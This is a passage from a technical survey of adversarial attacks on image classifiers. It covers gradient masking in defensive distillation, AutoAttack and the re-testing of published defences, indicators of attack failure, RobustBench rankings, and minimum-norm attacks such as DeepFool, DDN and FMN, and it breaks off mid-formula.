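The new attacks had an immediate use. Papernot and several co-authors had proposed a defence called defensive distillation, which appeared to cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It relies on a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing probabilities:

1. Train a network with a high temperature, such as T = 100.
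2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities for every class.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

During training, the second network learns to produce logits about T times larger than usual, to make up for the division. The logits are not divided when the network is in use, so they stay that large. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. The gaps between logits are then so large that softmax gives the winning class a probability very near 1, and 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds the other probabilities and the gradient to zero. This is a case of gradient masking, and it leaves L-BFGS with no direction to move in.

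L-BFGS worked again when Carlini and Wagner gave it a logit-based loss, and they note that dividing the logits by T before the softmax would also repair it. Here the optimiser and the model stay the same and only the loss changes, so this is stronger evidence that the loss matters than the modest gap between f1 and f6 on the undefended network. The margin f6 also grows about a hundredfold on a distilled network, but the search for c simply settles on a smaller weight. (AutoAttack, a later set of attacks, uses a loss that divides a similar margin by another difference between logits, so the scale cancels.)

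JSMA on probabilities ran into the same vanishing gradients. JSMA on logits avoided them but failed because it treats all logits as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target class's logit by 10 and a very unlikely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects the pixel, even though the unlikely class would still have no chance of being predicted. Larger logits magnify such mistakes. The fast gradient sign method kept failing even after division by T, and Carlini and Wagner say that they can't explain why.

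Carlini and Wagner's own three attacks succeeded on every image. On MNIST with random targets, the mean L2 distance was 1.76 for the ordinary network and 2.2 for the distilled one. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value, which is a little too strong for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the distance from 0.33 to 0.60. Even so, a distance of 0.60 is equivalent to shifting every pixel value by less than 3/255.

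They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. In the original work on distillation, the attack's success on MNIST had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same pattern with JSMA, but with the L2 attack they found no relation between temperature and mean distance (the correlation was −0.05). Raising the temperature had weakened the old attack without making the network more robust.

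Carlini and Wagner also broke the distilled network without using its gradients. They relied on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool another. The share of examples that transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half the data, rose with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one came close to 100% at κ = 40. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing transfer on any defence that might be blocking gradients.

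### Strength at a price

Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L2 and L∞ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. They chose not to publish exact running times because they had parallelised only some of the attacks. The attacks have adjustable settings, and in the notes to the released code, *nn robust attacks*, Carlini (2016) describes each setting as a trade-off between effectiveness and speed. Two papers that both report "the Carlini–Wagner attack" may therefore have run searches of very different thoroughness.

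*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) still calls Carlini and Wagner's attack the state of the art for small L2 perturbations, but finds it too slow for adversarial training, which has to attack new images throughout training. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (December 2025) still presents it as a benchmark that is stronger and needs more computation than the fast gradient sign method, which is a weak attack. In 2024, Cinà and colleagues had already ranked it against dozens of other implementations under a fixed limit on queries.

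The margin loss is now used well beyond Carlini and Wagner's own attack. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) breaks attacks down into interchangeable parts and lists cross-entropy and the Carlini–Wagner loss as two options for one of them. For instance, an attacker can use the margin loss in PGD, which keeps the perturbation within a fixed limit and takes much less computation than Carlini and Wagner's attack.

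## AutoAttack and the re-testing of published defences

By 2020, PGD with cross-entropy was the usual test for a new defence, and later attacks had broken many of the models that passed it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame PGD's fixed step size and its loss. If either suits the model badly, the attack misses adversarial examples, and the evaluator counts the original images as robust. Croce and Hein built a replacement, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning, and used it to re-test more than 50 published models.

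The step size can be too small or too large. If the steps are too small, a pixel value may be unable to cross the interval that an L∞ budget allows, as in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST attack. If the steps are 2ε, the full width of that interval, every step moves each value to one end or the other, so the attack never tests the values in between.

Intermediate step sizes usually work better, but the best one differs from model to model. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks, at seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss stopped rising early in the run except at very small step sizes, which didn't reach a higher loss by the end. A 1,000-step PGD test may therefore be little stronger than a much shorter one.

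### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's version of PGD, called Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the run. The user chooses only the number of steps, N. For an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Set the step size to 2ε.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step from the current point xₖ and project it, which gives a provisional point z.
3. Add momentum. The next point is xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁), projected again, so a quarter of the previous move carries over.
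4. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size. After halving it, go back to the best point on record and continue from there.

For N = 100, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack thus explores with large steps for the first fifth of the run, then gets more and more frequent chances to narrow the search. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

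- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss hasn't improved since then.

For example, if fewer than 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the attack halves the step size. The second condition catches cycles. A search that raises the loss for three steps and loses the gain on the fourth would pass the 75% test indefinitely without making overall progress. If the attack halves the step size at every checkpoint, the step size reaches ε/64 by step 93.

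A larger N gives a longer exploration phase, so the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. On the same four networks, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than fixed-step PGD for every N that Croce and Hein tried, from 25 to 1,000. It also nearly always reduced robust accuracy further.

### Why cross-entropy fails on large logits

A better step rule can't help if the gradient is zero. For an untargeted attack, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

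(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ·∇zᵢ over the other classes,

where ∇zᵢ is the gradient of class i's logit. When the network is nearly certain of the correct class, every term is tiny, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, as happened with defensive distillation. PGD under L∞ uses only the sign of the gradient, so tiny slopes would do no harm, but a value whose slope is exactly zero doesn't move.

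A model can get into this state without being any more robust. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not the predictions, because the largest logit stays the largest. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the second class has a probability of 0.24. Multiplying those logits by 200 reduces that probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent.

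Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence based on controlling a network's level sets. They divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD using cross-entropy loss at ε = 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the attack far more effective, although it does not change how the model classifies any image.

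Auto-PGD has the same problem when it uses cross-entropy. It left this model with 79.67% robust accuracy, against 81.30% on unmodified images, while the full AutoAttack left 40.22%. The defence's paper had reported 43.17%, so its evaluation had evidently used a suitable attack. Re-testing the model with standard PGD would have given almost twice the reported robust accuracy.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

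Carlini and Wagner's margin loss avoids the softmax, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits, so Croce and Hein worried that extreme rescaling could defeat it too. They divide the margin by another difference between logits. If z₍₁₎ is the largest logit and z₍₃₎ the third largest, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −(z_y − the largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the DLR loss at −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100) = −0.5, but reduces the cross-entropy from 0.14 to a number too small for the computer to store. Adding 10 to every logit also leaves the DLR loss unchanged.

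The DLR loss is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and positive when it is wrong. The denominator also affects the direction of the search. If the correct class leads by 2 and the second and third classes are tied, the loss is −1. If the third class then drops by 2, the loss rises to −0.5, even though the lead is unchanged. The attack can therefore raise the loss by concentrating on one rival class and pushing the others down.

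The targeted version of the loss, for a chosen class t, changes the numerator to z_y − z_t and replaces the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth largest. If the denominator were left unchanged, it would equal the numerator whenever the image was correctly classified and t was the third-ranked class, so the loss would stay at −1.

### Comparing step rules and losses on 43 models

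Croce and Hein compared the step rules and losses on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. Each attack used 100 steps and five restarts. They ran six versions of fixed-step PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. The version with momentum and a step size of ε/4 was most often the best. The table gives the models' average robust accuracy under that version and under Auto-PGD.

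| Loss | Best fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

On average, the loss matters more than the step rule. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR in Auto-PGD lowers robust accuracy by 5.5 points, while replacing fixed steps with Auto-PGD lowers it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The second figure somewhat understates the value of Auto-PGD, since a user of ordinary PGD has to find the best version first. Even compared with the best of the six PGD versions for each model, Auto-PGD did better on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR.

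On most of the models where it lost, the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the gradient so badly that PGD with huge steps succeeds as a kind of informed random search.

The margin and DLR losses perform similarly on average, and DLR is preferred mainly because its worst results are better. On individual models, attacks using the margin loss left up to 21 percentage points more robust accuracy than those using DLR, and never more than 5 points less. On the models trained for L2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

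### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as broken if any of them succeeds.

| Attack | Setting | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | one run of 100 steps | gradient of the loss |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 100 steps at each of 9 targets | gradient of the loss |
| FAB | 100 steps at each of 9 targets | gradients of the logits |
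| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | class scores only |

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack is a minimum-norm attack, which means it looks for the closest adversarial example. It does this by treating the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current point. An untargeted version has to approximate the boundary with every other class at each step, which takes too much computation and memory on datasets with many classes, so AutoAttack uses a version that handles one target at a time.

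Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of the image, checks the model's output, and keeps the change only if it brings the model closer to a mistake. It doesn't use gradients, so a defence that only makes gradients useless won't stop it.

The two Auto-PGD attacks use up to 2,000 queries per image, counting the forward and backward passes of each step separately. Square Attack brings the total to 7,000, excluding FAB. That is more than the 4,000 used in Mądry and colleagues' longest PGD run, but far fewer than in Carlini and Wagner's search.

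Croce and Hein chose targeted attacks because they did better in almost every comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although untargeted attacks usually did better on MNIST. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted DLR attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The comparison slightly favours the targeted attacks, which used 900 steps (100 for each of nine targets), while the untargeted attack used 500 (five runs of 100).

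### Results of the re-test

AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic models in the re-test. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the figure that the model's designers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Some of the comparisons are inexact, because some papers had used only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some of the models.

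The next table gives the robust accuracy of six CIFAR-10 models, in percent. The L∞ budget is 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031. "New training loss" is a network trained with a substitute for cross-entropy. "Jacobian regularisation" shapes the network's gradients during training, and "k-winners-take-all" keeps only the largest activations in each layer.

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
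|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Level sets | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 |
| New training loss | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

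Ordinary adversarial training lost only three points when re-tested, so the older PGD tests had been roughly right about it. Bilateral adversarial training's reported accuracy was 20 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training, but its re-tested accuracy was 17 points lower. The two most overrated defences had the highest reported accuracies of the six.

Each attack in the ensemble was weak against at least one defence. FAB left k-winners-take-all at its clean accuracy of 79.3%, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely lowered the accuracy of the model trained with the new loss. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable across all the models, and the accuracy it left was never more than 12 percentage points above that left by the best single attack. The largest gaps for the others were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

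Even AutoAttack's combined figure for robust accuracy can be far too high. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, Square Attack alone reduced the robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, less than half of the 18.5% in the table. The possible error is much smaller for one of the MNIST models, whose robust accuracy is mathematically proven to be at least 93.32%. AutoAttack's figure for that model is 93.96%, which is at most 0.64 points too high.

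Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised models, whose answer to the same image can change from one run to the next. In three of the tests they averaged 20 gradients at each point before taking a step, and left out FAB because it stops so close to the class boundary that a little randomness can return the image to the correct class. In the other six the randomness had little influence, so they used the ordinary attacks without averaging. In seven of the nine tests, robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure. Plain cross-entropy did best in these tests, probably because it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the label has changed, which makes the randomness less likely to change the label back.

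### Checking for failed attacks

Gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients, has two common forms. Shattered gradients come from a part of the model that isn't differentiable or is numerically unstable, as in defensive distillation. Stochastic gradients can be computed but are too noisy to follow, because the model is randomised or its loss is very jagged.

Carlini and colleagues (2019) proposed detecting such failures by comparing attacks. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and if it doesn't, following the gradient isn't helping. An attack that uses the model's gradients should beat attacks that don't, such as random search or examples transferred from another model. Doubling the number of steps should barely lower the model's accuracy, and if accuracy drops a lot, the shorter attack hadn't converged.

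These checks depend on someone remembering to run them. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, point out that 13 defences published after the guidelines still had faulty evaluations. They propose six automatic checks on the attack itself:

| Indicator | Raised when | Problem it detects | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or can't be computed | shattered gradients | use a substitute gradient for the faulty part |
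| Unstable predictions | the loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 points within 0.001 of the image | stochastic gradients | average the loss over many nearby points or random runs |
| Silent success | the last point fails but an earlier one succeeded | a software error | return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | the best loss still improves by at least 1% of its total change in the last 10 steps | too few steps, or steps too small | increase either |
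| Transfer failure | the example fools a stand-in model but not the real one | an attack that ignores part of the defence | attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even with no limit on ε | a search stuck in a flat region | change the loss |

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the usual way to supply a substitute gradient. The attack runs the real model on the forward pass, then replaces the derivative of the faulty part with a usable one on the backward pass, often by treating that part as if it left its input unchanged.

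Pintor and colleagues found a mistake called silent success in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, including *Foolbox*. The code returned the last point of the search even when an earlier one had already fooled the model.

They then examined seven defences whose original tests triggered at least one indicator, and repaired each attack accordingly. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images per model. For JPEG compression, which has no usable gradient, the figures before the repair come from adversarial examples generated on the undefended network.

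| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

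The evaluation of ensemble diversity, a defence made of several networks trained to differ from one another, was the simplest to fix. Its designers had used 10 steps of PGD, and raising that to 100 reduced robust accuracy from 48% to zero. DLR works poorly against deep neural rejection, a defence that adds an extra class for suspected attacks. The defence's scores are often nearly equal, so DLR's denominator is close to zero and the loss stops being informative. Cross-entropy works much better against this defence.

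The indicators detected no problems in two models whose evaluations were already sound. They are less convincing on six more models that had seemed well tested, five of them from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. On all six, Auto-PGD failed on some images even with no limit on the perturbation, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. But one of these, a 2019 model trained with extra unlabelled data, still had a best known robust accuracy of 59.53% on RobustBench in April 2026, the same figure AutoAttack gave in 2020. An attack can apparently fail on some images when the perturbation is unlimited and still give a good estimate of robust accuracy at the normal limit.

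A healthy-looking loss curve is also a poor guide to a model's robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. Adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves even when their robust accuracies differed substantially. They differed more clearly in the number of steps before the predicted label changed.

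### Sequential Difference Maximization

Rescaling isn't the only problem with cross-entropy. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it can rate a failed attack above a successful one, as the three-class example at the start showed. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give a real case from a ten-class model at an L∞ budget of 8/255. They attacked one image in two ways:

| | Correct class | Most probable wrong class | Cross-entropy | Result |
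|---|---|---|---|---|
| One changed image | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | attack fails |
| Another changed image | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | attack succeeds |

The failed attack spread the probability it took from the correct class over many wrong ones, so none of them overtook it.

To see how common this is, Liu and colleagues looked at CIFAR-10 images on which PGD failed but a Carlini–Wagner attack with the same budget succeeded. For one network there were 190 such images, and the cross-entropy was on average 0.105 higher for the PGD versions than for the Carlini–Wagner versions. They estimated the rate across their tests at 1.5% to 3% of images. This is probably a slight overcount, because it includes every such image even though the loss is only known to be higher on average.

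Their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), tries to maximise P_τ − P_y, where P_τ is the probability of the leading wrong class. This is the untargeted relative of f2, the probability gap that failed on most random targets in Carlini and Wagner's test. Liu and colleagues also found that optimising the gap directly tends to get stuck, so they work towards it in stages:

1. Lower the probability of the correct class, using −P_y as the loss.
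2. Starting from the result, raise the gap P_τ − P_y.
3. In each later stage n, raise the ratio (P_τ − P_y)/(P_τ − Pₙ), where Pₙ is the nth largest probability.
4. After stage 5, start a new cycle from the current point, until the steps run out.

The ratio in the third item applies while the model still classifies the input correctly. Once the model is wrong, the loss uses a modified denominator with the same aim. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45 for the correct class and 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05 for the others. In stage 3 the loss is −0.10/0.20 = −0.5. If the third probability falls to 0.10 and the fourth rises to 0.10, the loss improves to −0.10/0.25 = −0.4, even though the gap between the correct class and the leading wrong one is the same. Like DLR, the loss rewards the attack for holding down the classes that compete with the leading wrong one.

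Liu and colleagues tested SDM with 500 steps on two network designs, three datasets and four kinds of adversarial training. At 8/255, its average success rate was 3.9 to 4.6 points higher than Auto-PGD's, depending on the network and dataset. (These rates appear to count all test images, including those the model already gets wrong.)

Much of that gain probably comes from avoiding cross-entropy. Auto-PGD's results are within about 1.5 points of those of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, which suggests that Auto-PGD used the same loss. SDM's average lead over the Carlini–Wagner attack is smaller, between 1.4 and 2.6 points. SDM is 0.25 points weaker on average than the complete AutoAttack but needs only 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM in AutoAttack raised the success rate by 0.41 points, so SDM finds some adversarial examples that the original ensemble misses.

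SDM saves more time on ImageNet. On one large network, AutoAttack succeeded on 70.52% of images and took about 112 hours on one graphics processor, while SDM succeeded on 70.31% and took about three hours.

In Liu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD is ahead of SDM at budgets of 16/255 and above, by 92.93% to 92.63% at 16/255. This contradicts their claim that SDM is the strongest of the attacks they compared at every budget.

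SDM may also fail on models that mask their gradients. Its losses use probabilities, so, like f2, they have almost no slope when the network is very confident. Rescaling the logits should therefore stop SDM just as it stops cross-entropy. Nearly all the models in SDM's tests had undergone adversarial training, which tends to keep confidence moderate, so the results don't settle whether this happens.

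### The RobustBench rankings

The re-test grew into RobustBench, which ranks models by robust accuracy in a few fixed settings. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 186 robust models in four rankings:

| Dataset | Norm | ε | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 4/255 | 30 |

RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. It does this partly to stop researchers from building defences that only beat AutoAttack. Each entry lists the AutoAttack score and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy any accepted attack has produced. RobustBench also flags a score as possibly unreliable if Square Attack does better than the gradient-based attacks. This automates one of Carlini and colleagues'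 checks.

In April 2026, the top-ranked model on CIFAR-10 under L∞ was a large network from 2024, adversarially trained using 300 million synthetic images. It classified 93.68% of unmodified images correctly and 73.71% under attack. Mądry and colleagues' model scored 44.04% under attack, and a normally trained network scored zero.

Second place went to the same kind of network with MeanSparse added, which removes small variations in the network's internal features. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, higher than the leader's. But Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient for the added part reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, so the apparent gain from MeanSparse came from AutoAttack's failure. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack score alone and puts MeanSparse first.

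The same reversal occurs on CIFAR-100. RobustBench ranks a network trained with 50 million synthetic images first, at 42.66% robust accuracy, while the MeanSparse version of that network falls from 44.78% to 42.25% with the substitute gradient. The correction was larger for a CIFAR-10 defence built on differential equations. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when examples transferred from the network the defence was based on were added.

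MeanSparse models also have the highest AutoAttack scores in the other two rankings, with 87.28% on CIFAR-10 under L2 and 62.12% on ImageNet. Both figures are probably a few points too high, because attacking related models with a substitute gradient lowered their accuracy.

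## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

AutoAttack tests a model at one perturbation budget. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation, called minimum-norm attacks, have to balance the perturbation's size against misclassification. Carlini and Wagner did this by repeating the search with different penalty weights. Most later minimum-norm attacks are designed to avoid that repetition. DeepFool, which is older than Carlini and Wagner's attack, avoided it by calculating the distance to the class boundary.

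### The distance to a straight boundary

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from a two-class classifier with a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign gives the label. The boundary is where the score is zero, so a perturbation δ reaches it if w·δ = −f(x), and the attacker wants the shortest such δ.

An L∞ perturbation of size ε changes a linear score by at most ε‖w‖₁, as the derivation of the fast gradient sign method showed. The smallest ε that can cancel the score is therefore |f(x)|/‖w‖₁. The same argument works for other norms. Hölder's inequality states that |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ always makes the two sides equal. The distance to the boundary in the Lp norm is therefore

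|f(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

Mathematicians call the q-norm the dual of the p-norm. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are each other's.

Take an input with two values, w = (3, 4) and a score of 0.7:

| Norm | Dual norm of w | Distance | Shortest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | 0.14 | (−0.084, −0.112) |
| L∞ | 7 | 0.10 | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| L1 | 4 | 0.175 | (0, −0.175) |

All three perturbations lower the score by exactly 0.7, and each has the form of the best single gradient step under its norm.

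With more than two classes, DeepFool computes a distance for each wrong class by dividing its logit gap by the dual norm of the difference between the two logits' gradients. It then steps towards the nearest boundary, which may not be that of the class with the second-highest logit. For example, a class whose logit trails by 1 is 0.5 away if the gradient difference has a dual norm of 2, while a class that trails by 2 is 0.25 away if that norm is 8.

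A real network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool repeats the step, recomputing the gradients each time, until the label changes. This is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, and it usually needs fewer than three steps.

DeepFool's steps can fall short of the boundary or overshoot it. Suppose the score along a line is (3 − u)² − 1 and the search starts at u = 0. The boundary is at u = 2, and the first three steps land at 1.33, 1.87 and 1.99, approaching the boundary without crossing it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. If the score is instead 4 − u² and the search starts at u = 1, the boundary is again at 2, but the first step lands at 2.5. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops there without looking for a smaller perturbation. After the 1.02 scaling, it reports a distance of 1.53, although the true distance is 1.

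Each step of DeepFool takes one forward pass and a backward pass for every class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested it on six undefended networks and reported the average of ‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂, the size of the perturbation relative to the image. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average was 0.023 for DeepFool, 0.024 for L-BFGS and 0.12 for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took about a second per image, and L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds.

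The comparison is unfair to the fast gradient sign method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran that method with a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so most images received a larger perturbation than necessary. The gap would have been smaller if they had searched for the smallest working ε on each image, as Carlini and Wagner later did.

### DDN: letting success or failure set the radius

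*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* shows why a fixed penalty weight c can't replace Carlini and Wagner's slow search. The best c for different MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. The attack it introduces, DDN, has no c at all. It keeps a radius ε, initially 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, rescale it to a chosen length and add it to δ.
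2. If the image before this step already fooled the model, multiply ε by 0.95. If it didn't, multiply ε by 1.05.
3. Rescale δ so that its L2 length is exactly ε.
4. Clip the image to the pixel range and round it to 8-bit values.

The attack returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the model. The gradient affects only the direction of δ, while its length depends on whether the attack succeeds or fails. Rescaling the gradient also helps when the model is confident and the cross-entropy gradient is tiny, but not when the gradient is exactly zero.

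The 5% change in radius is based on the image format. A hundred 5% cuts in a row reduce ε from 1 to about 0.006, or 1.5/255, which is small enough to find a change of one step in one pixel value. Near the boundary, increases and decreases alternate. Each pair multiplies ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the radius slowly shrinks.

DDN uses one forward and one backward pass per step. The next table gives its median L2 distances on one undefended network per dataset, with the average number of gradients per image in brackets.

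| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.412 (54,007) | 0.145 (36,009) | 0.398 (21,309) |
| DeepFool | 2.291 (98) | 0.150 (25) | 0.266 (41) |
| DDN | 1.451 (100) | 0.133 (100) | 0.323 (100) |
| DDN, longer run | 1.434 (1,000) | 0.132 (1,000) | 0.319 (1,000) |

Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image. DDN failed only on 0.4% of the ImageNet images in the shorter run, and DeepFool failed on a quarter of the MNIST images. DDN took about 10 minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet images, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took more than 35 hours.

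DeepFool has the smallest median distance on ImageNet, but a difference in rounding may explain this. DDN rounds its images at every step, and the paper doesn't mention rounding for DeepFool. A distance of 0.266, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about an eighth of the step between adjacent pixel levels, so rounding might undo some of DeepFool's adversarial examples.

DeepFool's weakness is clearer on adversarially trained models. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, DeepFool's median perturbation size was 5.29, against 1.90 for DDN. At an L2 budget of 1.5, DeepFool left the model with 93.1% accuracy. Using the smallest perturbation found for each image by DeepFool, DDN or Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to 67.3% at the same budget.

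### FMN: one method for four norms

DDN's rescaling step suits L2 but not every norm. Multiplying a perturbation by 0.95 does not reduce its L0 size, because the same number of values are still changed. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces FMN, an attack that keeps the adjustable radius but replaces the rescaling with a projection, which changes δ only when it exceeds the radius. FMN also replaces cross-entropy with the logit margin L, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit.

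At each step, FMN updates the radius by one of three rules:

- If the search hasn't found an adversarial example yet, ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L/‖∇L‖_q. This adds DeepFool's estimate of the remaining distance to the current size of δ.
- If it has found one but the current image doesn't fool the model, ε grows by a small percentage.
- If the current image fools the model, ε shrinks by the same percentage, or to the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

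It then moves δ along the gradient and projects it back within ε. For L∞, the projection clips each value of δ, and for L2 it scales down the whole perturbation. For L1, it reduces the size of every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the sizes add up to no more than ε. For L0, it keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. The percentage and the step length both decrease during the run, which reduces oscillation around the boundary. A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), starts with no limit on ε so that the search can explore freely at first.

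Each FMN step requires one forward and one backward pass, plus the projection. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model under L∞, FMN took 25 milliseconds per forward pass, while FAB, which has to compute a gradient for every class, took 85 milliseconds. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary towards the original, took 61 milliseconds.

Pintor and colleagues ran 1,000 steps on 1,000 images for each of four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 models. They tuned the attacks in two ways, either choosing the best settings for each image separately or using one setting for all images. These are FMN's median distances on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model:

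| Norm | Tuned for each image | One setting for all images |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 8 | 11 |
| L1 | 3.04 | 4.28 |
| L2 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| L∞ | 0.032 | 0.034 |

Tuning matters even more for the Brendel–Bethge attack. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model under L0, its median perturbation was 8 when tuned for each image, slightly better than FMN's 9. With one setting for all images, it was 152, against 33 for FMN. Which attack ranks higher therefore depends on who does the tuning and how much computation they can spend on it.

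The per-image results also required more computation than the 1,000 queries Pintor and colleagues report. That figure counts only forward passes, and FMN's results keep the best of 12 runs. Counting forward and backward passes in all 12 runs gives 24,000 queries per image.

### ALMA: a penalty weight that changes during the run

A projection has to be worked out for each norm, and some distances, such as those based on human colour perception, have no convenient one. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, went back to penalties, which work with any differentiable distance, and removed the repeated search. Their attack, ALMA, minimises

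D(x + δ, x) + P(d, ρ, μ),

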